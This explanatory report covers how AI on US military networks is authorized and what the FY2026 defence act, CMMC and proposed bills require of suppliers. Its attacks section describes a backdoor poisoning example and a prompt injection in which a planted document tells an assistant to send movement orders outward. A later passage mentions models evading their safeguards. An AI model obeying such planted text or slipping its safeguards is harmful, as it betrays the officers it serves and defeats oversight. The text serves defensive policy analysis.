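# Compulsory cybersecurity certification for AI on military networks: what the tests would have to show

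## How systems are cleared to join a military network

Armed forces use computer networks for much of their work, including supply records, intelligence reports and orders, and they are now putting artificial intelligence (AI) on those networks. Cybersecurity certification is a formal statement, made after an assessment, that a supplier, component or whole system meets stated requirements. US law now mandates security requirements for AI on military networks, and these could lead to a certificate. Any such certificate would have to fit into the existing procedure, in which a responsible official must grant an authorization to operate (ATO) before software may run on a US military network. By granting an ATO, the official formally accepts the risk of running that system for a particular mission.

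Testing, assessment, certification and authorization are different acts. Testing means running a system and recording what it does. Assessment means judging, from tests, documents and interviews, whether the required safeguards are in place and working. Certification puts a favourable judgement in writing so that people who did not take part can rely on it. Authorization is the decision whether to allow the system onto the network, and the official who makes it is accountable for the consequences. That official may authorize a system with known faults because the mission is urgent, or refuse one that passed every test because it does not suit the job.

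Two invented systems serve as examples throughout. The drone classifier is an image-recognition model on a surveillance drone. It identifies vehicles in the camera's pictures and sends its findings to a command network. The staff assistant is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. It runs on a classified network, where it searches reports, drafts orders and calls other software.

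### Inside, alongside and outside the network

The staff assistant's servers, databases and model all lie within one authorization boundary, the line around everything that a single authorization to operate (ATO) covers. Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), the instruction that governs the process, the authorizing official draws that line, and no system may begin operating without a valid authorization. If the servers belong to a commercial cloud company, the cloud service also needs clearance at a level that matches the data. A service that has passed the federal government's standard cloud review may hold public military information, but it needs extra safeguards before it may hold anything else.

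The drone classifier is an outside platform. Its computer flies on the drone, and only its findings enter the command network, through a gateway that inspects and filters them. The drone and the link each need their own clearance. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), an AI system that exchanges data with anything beyond its boundary must have an interconnection security agreement, which sets out how the two systems interact and on whose authority. One reason is that the people defending the network might otherwise mistake the AI's traffic for an intruder's. A department-wide risk committee authorizes links that cross between classification levels or join a partner's network. The gateway can check a message's format and sender, but not whether a truck reported in the message was really there.

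The third case is a contractor's own network. The company that built the drone classifier may well keep military imagery and a copy of the model on its office servers. The Pentagon requires an ATO for systems a contractor runs on its behalf, but not for the contractor's ordinary business network. There it relies on contract terms and on CMMC, its scheme for checking how contractors protect its sensitive but unclassified information. This gap matters for AI because an attacker could copy the model from the office servers without accessing the military network.

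### The steps to an ATO

The procedure that leads to an ATO is the Risk Management Framework (RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, developed it, and the Pentagon adopted it. Its seven steps are prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. The staff assistant would go through them roughly as follows.

Preparation means naming the people responsible, listing the kinds of information the assistant will handle, and defining its boundary. Finding the right official can take months, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of the ATO process from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each for a different line of work, and no single directory lists who covers what. If the assistant will also process the most tightly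 held intelligence, which could expose sources and methods, it needs a second ATO from the intelligence agencies.

Next, the system's owner categorizes it by rating the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. For the assistant, these losses might mean a secret leaking, someone altering a draft order, or the service failing during an operation. The rating is less stable for an AI system than usual, because the assistant may combine many reports into a summary more sensitive than any of them. The Department of Defense guide recommends that owners review a system's outputs as it develops, in case it belongs in a higher category.

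The owner then selects controls, which are required safeguards or practices, such as access logging, that an assessor can check for. NIST's catalogue holds more than 1,000 of them, and Carroll puts the usual baseline for a military system at several hundred. The owner may tailor this baseline but has to record each departure in the security plan, where the authorizing official will see it. The next step is to put the controls in place and describe how each one works. Software designed for a platform that the military has already cleared can inherit more than 80 per cent of its controls from that platform.

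At the assessment step, an assessor checks whether the controls are correctly implemented, work as intended and produce the desired result. The authorizing official, or a designated representative, selects the assessor and decides how independent the assessor must be. By default, the assessor is the chief information security officer of the military department or agency concerned, who may delegate the role. Outside contractors can carry out the assessment. Any remaining weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists the fixes still needed.

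The authorizing official reviews the security plan, the assessment report and the list of outstanding repairs, then issues a written decision. The official can grant a full authorization to operate (ATO), grant an ATO with conditions, give temporary permission to test, or refuse. There is no separate certification step. Under the present rules, a certificate for an AI model would be one more document for the official to review, and the official could still refuse authorization.

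Only government personnel may serve as authorizing officials, and they may not delegate the authorization decision. Under the Department of Defense instruction, they should preferably be senior leaders from the organisation that owns the mission, so that the same person weighs mission needs against security requirements. If a system's risk is rated "High" or "Very High", the chief information officer of the military department or agency must also record agreement or disagreement before the official issues the authorization to operate. After that, the system owner monitors changes, reviews take place at least once a year, and the official may downgrade or revoke the authorization at any time.

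How well this process works is hard to measure. Carroll looked for government data on how long an authorization to operate (ATO) takes and found no benchmarks, so her account rests on official documents, earlier audits and practitioners' experience. Practitioners describe officials who answer for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff, and who come to treat a complete, familiar-looking file as proof that a system is secure. Assessments range from a phone call to a physical audit. These reports come from people with grievances and do not show how common each problem is, but they suggest that two systems with the same ATO may have received very different scrutiny.

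Carroll explains that an ATO covers the people, procedures and technology together, for one mission. A second headquarters that wants to use the same staff assistant for different work therefore currently needs a separate ATO, although officials may reuse each other's assessments.

The RMF is being replaced, at least on paper. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department said, in a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), that the old framework relied too heavily on "static checklists and manual processes", and it promised to move away from assessments that capture a single moment. CMMC stays in place alongside the new construct, according to *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025), a note by the law firm Akin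 Gump. The changeover is slow. The RMF instruction still appeared that November on CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), an overview of the department's cybersecurity rules. In August 2026 Carroll still described the ATO process by its RMF steps and thought it too early to say what the new construct had changed.

### What AI adds

Under the Department of Defense guide, the computing system that hosts an AI model needs an ATO. The model does not get its own, because it counts as a component of that system. Components go through a lighter procedure called "Assess Only". For a model, this produces evidence that is added to the host system's file, including scan results, test results, a list of the model's software parts and a record of where the model was acquired. Adding a model to a system that already has an ATO typically does not require a new one, though the authorizing official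 makes the final decision. This default is sensible for most components but fits the staff assistant less well, because nearly everything the assistant does comes from the model.

AI models are harder to assess than ordinary software because no programmer writes the rules they follow. In ordinary software, a reviewer can, with patience, trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. The drone classifier's rule for telling a fuel truck from a bus is spread across millions of numbers, the model weights, which training adjusts until the classifier labels example pictures correctly. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the research organisation MITRE, describes models as essentially opaque and often non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. It warns that assessors trained on conventional systems may miss threats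 specific to AI.

Malicious inputs are a further problem. Attacks on conventional software through malicious data usually exploit a programming mistake, which a patch removes. An AI model can fail on a hostile image or paragraph even when the surrounding code works correctly. A security control may ensure that only authorized drones send images, but a behavioural test, which measures what the AI does on chosen inputs, is needed to check whether the classifier reads those images correctly when somebody has tried to deceive it.

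Training data and weights must also be protected. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, everyone must assume that the model now contains that information and might reveal it under clever questioning. A staff assistant trained further on secret reports would therefore have to be treated as secret. This complicates the common practice of building software on a less sensitive network and then moving it to the operational one, because a model that has learned from secret data cannot be moved back for repairs.

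Kressel and colleagues think the existing process can accommodate AI with its steps largely unchanged. They divide a system into its environment, software platform, model and data, attach AI threats to the controls that bear on each, and give assessors extra interview questions. Carroll is less hopeful about the assessors. In her view, judging a model's training data and decision boundaries takes skills that bear no resemblance to those needed to complete an RMF file. The two positions are partly compatible, since the extra questions would help only assessors who can judge the answers. The Pentagon has not settled what a good answer is. In its guide, it acknowledges that no single set of criteria is sufficient for every model, lets owners choose which of the listed safeguards apply, and tells authorizing officials that they are not responsible for a model's performance, although the performance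 figures should inform their decision.

### The attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025 edition), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, sorts attacks by the type of AI, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Those three facts about the attacker make up most of a threat model, the statement of who might attack a system and how. The taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as the drone classifier, from generative AI, such as the staff assistant. Four families of attack matter most for these two systems.

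The first kind of attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion, alters the model's inputs. The attacker makes an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed so that the model gets it wrong, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice anything wrong. In one experiment, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a vision system misclassified the signs. An enemy might try the same on the drone classifier by putting painted panels on the roof of a truck, without touching the drone or the network.

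Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. The first cases, in 2006 and 2008, involved software that learned to recognise computer worms and spam. A particularly troublesome kind of poisoning leaves a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose an attacker secretly adds a few hundred pictures to the drone classifier's training set, all showing military trucks with a small mark on the roof and labelled as civilian. The finished model may do well on every ordinary test, because no test picture has the mark, and still classify any marked truck as civilian.

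Extraction attacks aim to get information out of a model. Vassilev and colleagues class them as privacy attacks, a category that also covers secrets about the model itself. An attacker who can query a model and study its replies may be able to recover pieces of its training data, or learn enough about the model to reproduce it. A subtler attack, membership inference, establishes only whether a particular record was in the training data. Even that could be harmful for the drone classifier, because an adversary who learns that pictures of a certain airfield were in the training set also learns that someone photographed the airfield. Encryption during training does not solve the problem, since the information leaks through the working model's answers.

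The staff assistant is most exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text, and may fail to tell them apart. For example, an adversary might let friendly forces obtain a document, knowing that it will end up in the report database. The document contains a line telling any AI system to copy the latest movement orders into its next outgoing message. When an officer asks for a summary of recent reports, the assistant retrieves the document and reads that line while working with the officer's access rights. NIST's index lists this attack under availability, integrity and privacy because its effects depend on what the model can access.

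Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the model. A white-box attack assumes the attacker knows everything about it, which is a harsh assumption but useful for finding the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the results, yet recent methods for evading a classifier typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Criminals sometimes use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The analysis found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used simple techniques such as cropping and blurring instead of the mathematical methods common in the research literature.

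Defences for machine-learning systems are harder to vouch for than those in other parts of computer security. Engineers can prove that some encryption methods are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use, and that some mathematical results limit how well common defences can work. People adopt most of these defences because they have held up in trials so far, but researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by designing attacks specifically against them.

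## What the law requires of AI suppliers so far

Congress has ordered security rules for military AI even though dependable defences do not yet exist. It did so in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets US defence policy, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 covers AI suppliers, section 1512 the Pentagon's own AI security policy, section 1532 AI from hostile countries, and section 1533 a team to assess models. Only section 1532 bans anything. The other three instruct the Secretary of Defense to write rules or set up a team, and suppliers are bound only when officials put the resulting requirements into their contracts. Suppliers' firmest duties today come from older rules on protecting government information. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its plan to have outsiders check that companies follow those older rules.

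### Section 1513: the order to write supplier rules

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, first requires the Secretary to develop a framework for applying cybersecurity and physical security standards to the AI that the department acquires.

The framework must protect any AI or machine-learning system that the department acquires, along with everything involved in developing and deploying it: source code, model weights, details of the methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. For the drone classifier, this means the labelled pictures and the test programs as well as the finished model. Including the test programs makes sense because an intruder who could edit them might get a sabotaged classifier through its checks, and one who only read them would learn which tricks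 the tests don't check for.

The definition of who must comply is narrower. A "covered entity" has a contract or other agreement with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology. The company that built the drone classifier qualifies, as would a cloud company that hosts the staff assistant. A firm that the classifier's maker hires to label its pictures has no agreement with the department, so on a literal reading it is not a covered entity, even though an attacker might find it the easiest place to poison the data. The Pentagon could cover such firms by making the main contractor impose the requirements on its subcontractors, as it already does with rules on sensitive information.

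Congress listed seven subjects that the framework must cover:

- risks to and from the workforce, including insiders
- training in AI-specific threats
- supply chains, including counterfeit parts and poisoned data
- adversarial tampering
- accidental exposure or theft of AI systems or data
- security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reports
- an evaluation of commercial products for monitoring AI

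The list names poisoning, and theft covers much of what an extraction attack does. It is less clear whether the list covers evasion. Painted panels on the roof of a truck deceive the classifier without altering it, whereas *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, illustrates adversarial tampering with attackers who compromise hardware, software, data or processes. If the department interpreted tampering that way, the classifier could satisfy all seven items and still mistake the truck for a bus. The list is not exhaustive, because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, so officials can add evasion, but Congress did not expressly require them to.

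Requirements must rise with the harm that theft of the technology or tampering with it would cause. The department must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest skilled attackers most. Under the strictest requirements, a supplier would have to provide protection similar to that of a national security system. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), a set of instructions to contracting officers, repeats the legal definition of that term. The term covers systems for intelligence, for the command of forces and for weapons, and any system that holds classified information, but not routine payroll or logistics software. A commercial AI company in the top tier might therefore have to guard the weights on its own premises roughly as the military guards a command system, even if the model had never handled classified information.

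Section 1513 does not define "similar" or set the level of capability at which the top tier begins. The emphasis on capability suits the staff assistant better than the drone classifier, a small, specialised image model that is unlikely to count as highly capable even though its mistakes could get civilians killed. Congress added that, where feasible, any extra requirements for the top tier should suit all of the department's software, with AI-specific parts as needed. That favours familiar controls, such as restricting who can copy a file, over tests of what a model does.

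The framework must also, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on references such as NIST's 800 series of security publications and take effect as an extension of existing Pentagon schemes, including CMMC.

The Secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's rulebook for contracts, or take similar action, so that covered entities have to follow the framework's best practices. Officials must tailor the rules, as far as practicable, to the work each company does, so a company that trains a model should not face the same requirements as one that only stores it.

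Congress also required the Secretary to weigh what security requirements would do for the department, for national security and for US technological leadership. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the security risks that the requirements would reduce. Where feasible, the rules should let the department compare competing requirements openly and see what it gives up by choosing one over another. The text doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable for a given reduction in the risk of theft, so two secretaries could apply this clause in good faith and write very different rules.

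Crowell & Moring point out that neither the framework nor the contract rule has a deadline. The framework must include a timetable, funding needs and measures of progress, and Congress asked for a status update by 16 June 2026. CMMC gives some idea of the possible pace. It began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act, and the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025.

Section 1513 does not require a certificate. The word "certification" appears in it only as part of CMMC's name, and Congress did not specify who should check that suppliers comply. Suppliers would need a certificate only if the department extended CMMC to AI and kept CMMC's outside assessors. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that the framework "must" extend existing schemes such as CMMC, leaving out the section's words about feasibility. That omission made little practical difference then, but it makes more now.

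### The Pentagon's own policy, banned models and the assessment team

Section 1512 concerns the department itself. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the Secretary 180 days, which ran out on 16 June 2026, to put in place a department-wide policy for the security of AI systems and the models used in national defence. The policy must cover a system's whole life and address a list of named attacks, including prompt injection, model extraction, data leakage, tampering and supply-chain attacks. The list also includes jailbreaks, in which a user words a request to get round a model's restrictions, and serialization attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in a model file so that the code runs when a computer loads the file.

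This list fits the staff assistant's problems better than the one in section 1513. It again doesn't name adversarial examples, but the policy must set standards for "governance, testing, auditing, and monitoring" that protect systems from corruption and unauthorised manipulation, and an official could reasonably read manipulation to include a painted truck. This wording comes closer than any other in the act to requiring evidence about how a model behaves. It applies to the department's policy, so it would affect suppliers indirectly, such as when an authorizing official asks for test results before granting an ATO.

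Congress also ordered a review of how well the department's AI security works, with a report due to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. It asked for the review to cover current practice and its gaps, the risks from AI software that staff use without permission, the risks from models made in countries of concern, and any further powers or money the department needs. An honest account of the gaps would help anyone designing a certificate, because it would show which safeguards the department itself cannot yet demonstrate.

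Section 1532, by contrast, restricts AI systems according to where they come from. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises it as a ban on the department using or acquiring AI from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The law firm WilmerHale, in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, reads the ban as also applying to contractors and to systems under foreign influence or control. The Secretary may grant waivers case by case, for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism.

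A banned model stays banned however well it performs in tests. A model that passes the origin rule may still be insecure, since an attacker can poison an American company's training data too. The ban is simple to apply when a product has one known maker, but harder when a domestic company has taken foreign weights, trained them further and sold the result under its own name.

The Pentagon also has an older power to exclude particular suppliers. Under the contract instructions in the Department of War's deviation memo, the Secretary of Defense or the secretary of a military department may act against a supply-chain risk when buying information technology for a national security system. Such a risk is that an adversary might sabotage the system or insert an unwanted function into it. Two senior officials must first jointly recommend the step, based on an intelligence assessment. The secretary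 must then find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Using this power is optional, and it does not give suppliers a list of tests to pass in advance.

Section 1533 is more likely to produce such a list. It requires the Secretary to set up a team from across the department to assess AI models, by June 2026 according to WilmerHale. By June 2027 the team must complete an assessment framework for the AI that the department develops and buys, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. A behavioural test needs performance standards and testing procedures, and section 1513 mentions neither. But both sections cover security requirements, so a supplier could have to meet two frameworks unless the people writing them coordinate.

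Several smaller provisions affect the same work. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 1521 sets time limits for authorizing officials who handle cloud-hosted systems. That should help suppliers who wait months for an ATO, though it leaves less time for unfamiliar tests. Section 1507 bars the Secretary from eliminating certain red teams (groups that test systems by attacking them) without first making a formal statement to Congress. For the intelligence agencies, section 6603 requires policies on testing standards for publicly available AI models in classified settings, and section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. If the staff assistant also handled intelligence reports, its owner might have to satisfy the agencies' standards as well as the Pentagon's.

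### CMMC and its suspension

CMMC, the scheme that Congress told the Pentagon to extend, has three levels, which the Department of War describes on its CMMC page. Level 1 protects federal contract information, meaning non-public material that a company receives from the government or produces for it under a contract. The company assesses itself every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 protects controlled unclassified information, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Its 110 requirements come from NIST's publication 800-171. Under the original design, some companies could assess themselves at Level 2, others had to hire a certified outside assessor, and government assessors handled Level 3.

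The maker of the drone classifier would probably need Level 2 because it keeps military imagery on its office servers. The assessor would check, for example, who can open the files and how the company records access, but these checks would not involve running the classifier.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme over three years. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), a final rule of September 2025, put CMMC into contracts. KPMG (2025) set out the timetable that followed:

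| Phase | Planned start | What contracts would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 |
| 2 | November 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2, where applicable |
| 3 | November 2027 | Certification at Level 3, where applicable |
| 4 | November 2028 | The applicable CMMC level in all contracts |

On 13 July 2026, four months before Phase 2 was due to begin, the Pentagon suspended the scheme in two memoranda, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). In the first, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, halted the move to Phase 2 and began a 60-day review of the whole programme. In the second, Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, directed officials to remove outside and government certification from contracts and invitations to bid.

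Besides postponing a date, the suspension ended the department's option to demand an outside assessment in particular cases, which it had during Phase 1, as a law-firm note on Mondaq explains. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, the instructions that accompanied Davies's memorandum, now allow officials to ask only for self-assessment at Level 1 or Level 2. Officials must amend open invitations to bid and remove the outside requirement from an existing contract before its next extension or at its next routine modification. The government still carries out selected assessments of its own.

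Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) describes a memo of 3 September in which John Tenaglia, the department's director of contracting policy, ordered contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts. The memo is a class deviation, an instruction to depart from the published regulation across a whole category of contracts, and reversing it takes more work than lifting a suspension. But Tenaglia had already signed an earlier revision of the deviation in July, which told contracting officers to help "remove or revise" CMMC requirements in new and existing contracts. That revision was to last until the department rescinded it or wrote it into the permanent regulations.

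The review period ended on 11 September. The CMMC task force has since outlined several short- and medium-term steps for the scheme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (27 October 2026).

### What contractors must still do

Suppliers must still protect information, even without the outside assessors. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, lists the continuing requirements as self-assessments, compliance with NIST 800-171, scores entered in a government database, and an annual affirmation that the company still complies. DFARS clause 252.204-7012 also remains in force and requires contractors to safeguard defence information and report cyber incidents.

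In June 2026 the Justice Department settled with Logzone, a company that had allegedly given itself a nearly perfect score. Washington Technology reports that a Pentagon audit found the score wildly inaccurate and that Logzone paid roughly $500,000. The case shows that companies can have to pay for inaccurate self-assessments, at least when an auditor checks them. It also shows that the Pentagon can have a near-perfect score on file for a company that has not earned one.

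Despite the Pentagon's pause, a small AI company may still need an outside certificate if it wants to sell through a large defence contractor. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a firm that assesses contractors. About 78 per cent of respondents were continuing towards certification or already had it at Level 2. Among main contractors, only 23 per cent were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, and about 40 per cent had not decided. Redspin earns money from certification and its respondents may be unusually committed to it, so these figures probably overstate the enthusiasm.

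### Building on a suspended scheme

The suspension did not repeal section 1513, and the department can still do what the section requires. CMMC consists of a list of requirements, a contract clause that makes them binding, and a way of checking compliance. The suspension left the list and the clause in place. Officials could add AI security requirements to the list, put them in contracts and let each supplier assess itself. The requirements would then be compulsory, but no one outside the company would confirm that it had met them.

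On the text alone, the department has the stronger case that CMMC without outside assessments would satisfy Congress. Congress could have written outside assessment into section 1513 but did not. It told the department to use existing schemes as far as feasible, named CMMC as one of them, and required officials to weigh the drawbacks of delay. When the Pentagon announced the suspension, it similarly cited speed and lower barriers for smaller companies. The opposing argument is that the Pentagon had already scheduled outside assessments when Congress passed the act in December 2025, so lawmakers who told it to extend CMMC presumably had the whole scheme in mind.

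CMMC would in any case have needed more than a few extra requirements to cover AI, because its duties depend on the kind of information a company holds. The drone classifier's maker developed its model under a military contract, so the weights may well count as protected information. A commercial AI company trains a model for its own business and sells it to many customers. It does not obviously create or hold the weights on the government's behalf, so CMMC as it stands may not require the company to protect them. Section 1513 expressly mentions model weights. To extend CMMC to weights like these, the department would have to change what brings a company under the scheme.

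The top tier is a further difficulty because section 1513 calls for protection similar to that of national security systems, while CMMC protects unclassified information. The RMF, or the construct replacing it, looks like a more natural source for those requirements, because military systems at that level already go through it. But the RMF ends in an official's decision about one system for one mission, whereas CMMC could have given a supplier a status to show to every military customer. The outside check that would have made that status persuasive is the part of CMMC now suspended.

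### Commercial models on classified networks

The armed forces have not waited for the framework either. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers of the most advanced AI models. It then began rolling out a generative AI tool, GenAI.mil, to millions of military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), an article on the news site DefenseScoop, reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over limits on military use of its models.

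So something like the staff assistant is now plausible. The systems that host these models still need an ATO, but authorizing officials have no settled standard for the evidence they should require. Section 1533 sets a deadline of June 2027 for the assessment framework, more than a year after the agreements. An official who authorizes one of these models before then has to decide alone how much testing is enough or rely on a colleague's earlier decision.

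### The Banks–Gillibrand bill and the next defence act

A bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make the largest AI suppliers report more to the Pentagon. Vincent described the bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, on 8 October. It would give the Secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions in the bill.

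Those companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to model weights and training. They would also have to report any unauthorised access, theft or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. At least every 90 days, each company would have to certify that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

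The two reporting periods start from different events, which could matter. A company usually knows when it has discovered a theft, but it has to judge whether an AI agent's odd action is "material", and it may spend weeks deciding before the seven days begin. The bill's certification is also weaker than what an assessor would call certification, because a company would be vouching for its own disclosures. Even so, officials would get information that existing rules may not give them. A contractor must already report certain cyber incidents, but when a model gets round its own safeguards during a company's internal tests, there may be no intrusion to report.

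The $100 million threshold exempts small firms from the paperwork. Contracts as large as those from 2025 would exceed it if officials counted their maximum value, but perhaps not if they counted only the money spent. The maker of the drone classifier would probably fall below it either way. As with the top tier in section 1513, the heaviest duties would fall on large suppliers of general-purpose models, and a small company whose model helps to pick out targets might avoid them.

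The annual defence act for fiscal 2027 could alter any of these arrangements, but Congress had not finished it by mid-November 2026, and the fiscal 2026 provisions stand until a new act passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version, S. 4784, by 18 votes to 9 on 11 June. Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* reports that a vote on 14 July to move towards debate in the full Senate failed by 50 to 46. The House has its own bill, H.R. 8800. On 17 November, as Democrats prepared to take control of both chambers, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiating and passing a joint version among Congress's unfinished tasks.

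### Allied rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the drone classifier. If a maker sells a commercial model to both civilians and the military, the act still covers the civilian uses, and a military buyer might ask to see the documentation the maker prepared for those uses.

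Britain, like the United States, separates the defence ministry's duties from those of its suppliers. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, governs how the ministry develops and uses AI. Defence Standard 05-138 sets cybersecurity requirements for suppliers according to the risk of the contract. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work in February 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard is intended to help show that projects respect international law and the alliance's values, but a classifier could meet such a standard and still be easy to fool with paint.

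## What is certified and what counts as evidence

Certification of an AI product might cover the company that made the product, the model on its own, or a finished system doing a particular job, so a military buyer has to ask which. The US government already has a scheme for each, but an AI staff assistant that satisfied any one of them could still leak the movement orders it handles.

### Supplier, component and system

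CMMC covers suppliers. Suppose the company that trained the staff assistant's language model meets all 110 requirements of Level 2, and an outside assessor confirmed this before the Pentagon's suspension. The company controls who can open its files, keeps good logs and has never lost anything to an intruder. Its model may still follow an instruction hidden in a captured report, because that weakness comes from how language models read text. The assistant probably also has several suppliers. One firm trained the model, another hosts it, and a third connected it to the report database and the message system. The buyer learns nothing about the third firm's work from a certificate for the first.

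The established scheme for components is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The maker writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist, the features that resist them, and the conditions in which the maker expects customers to run it. A licensed laboratory then examines and attacks one version of the product in one configuration, and a national authority issues the certificate. About thirty countries recognise each other's certificates up to agreed limits. US policy generally requires such an evaluation before a commercial security product goes into a national security system.

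A laboratory could evaluate the staff assistant's model this way, but it would take the maker's assumptions about the surroundings as given. The maker might assume that only authorised users supply text, which is true on the laboratory's test machine. If the integrator then adds a search tool, text also arrives from thousands of reports that nobody has vetted for hidden instructions. If the integrator adds a messaging tool as well, a manipulated model that could previously only write a misleading paragraph can send it, with attachments, under an officer's name. The weights are the same, and the certificate is still accurate about the product the laboratory tested.

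An ATO covers the assembled system, so it is the only one of these schemes in which somebody should look at the model, tools, documents and users together. It is weakest on what happened before the assessor arrived, including the model's training. The assessor can't see who labelled the data or whether a copy of the weights left the supplier's premises, and relies on other people's evidence for most of this history.

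Kressel and colleagues point out that when a system uses a bought-in AI service, the provider usually implements part of each control and the system's owner implements the rest. They want the security documents to record exactly who is responsible for which part. Otherwise, a provider might filter the model's replies for secrets while the headquarters assumes that the filter also covers attachments.

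The schemes can support each other. If a component certificate rests on the assumption that only authorised users supply text, the system's assessor can check on site whether that is true. Supplier checks give some reason to believe that nobody tampered with the model before it reached the laboratory.

### One model, two missions

Suppose two headquarters buy the same model, with identical weights. The first uses it to summarise maintenance reports written by its own mechanics, and an officer reads every draft before it is sent on. The second uses it on captured papers and statements from informants, and lets it request drone flights.

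An enemy would have to tamper with a mechanic's report to plant an instruction at the first headquarters, but at the second could write one on a sheet of paper and leave it where soldiers will find it. The attack might lead the first headquarters to order the wrong spare parts and the second to send its drones away from the site of an ambush.

An ATO for the first mission therefore can't show whether the second is safe. According to Carroll, program managers and contractors often mistake another program's ATO, a cloud provider's clearance or a place on a list of approved software for blanket permission.

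Reciprocity, one organisation's acceptance of another's security assessment, should at least save the second headquarters from starting again. Under the Department of Defense guide, the second headquarters' official would review the first's test results, authorization documents, acquisition records and development process against the needs of the new mission. Evidence such as scan results, the supplier's records and scores from tests of the model without tools should carry over. Results from tests of hidden instructions mostly would not, because they depend on what the model reads and what its tools can do.

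Carroll finds that reciprocity has disappointed for reasons that have little to do with such differences. Authorizing officials ask for different controls and paperwork even when the missions are alike. Existing assessments are hard to find and obtain because nobody can search across the repositories and the original official has to approve access by hand. The second official must then work out which parts apply, which is especially hard when a cloud provider shares responsibility for a control. Officials also gain little by accepting somebody else's work. A 2024 Pentagon playbook encourages reciprocity and tells officials to take disputes to the department's chief information officer, but some officials never learn that a reusable assessment exists.

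Carroll illustrates this with an invented program to buy a drone swarm. The program obtains an ATO from the Air Force, then offers the file to an Army official whose unit would use the swarm in much the same way. The Army official finds the format difficult, values different controls, prefers another method of assessment and declines to issue an ATO. The program manager builds a second file rather than wait for the dispute to be escalated, which duplicates work that reciprocity was meant to avoid.

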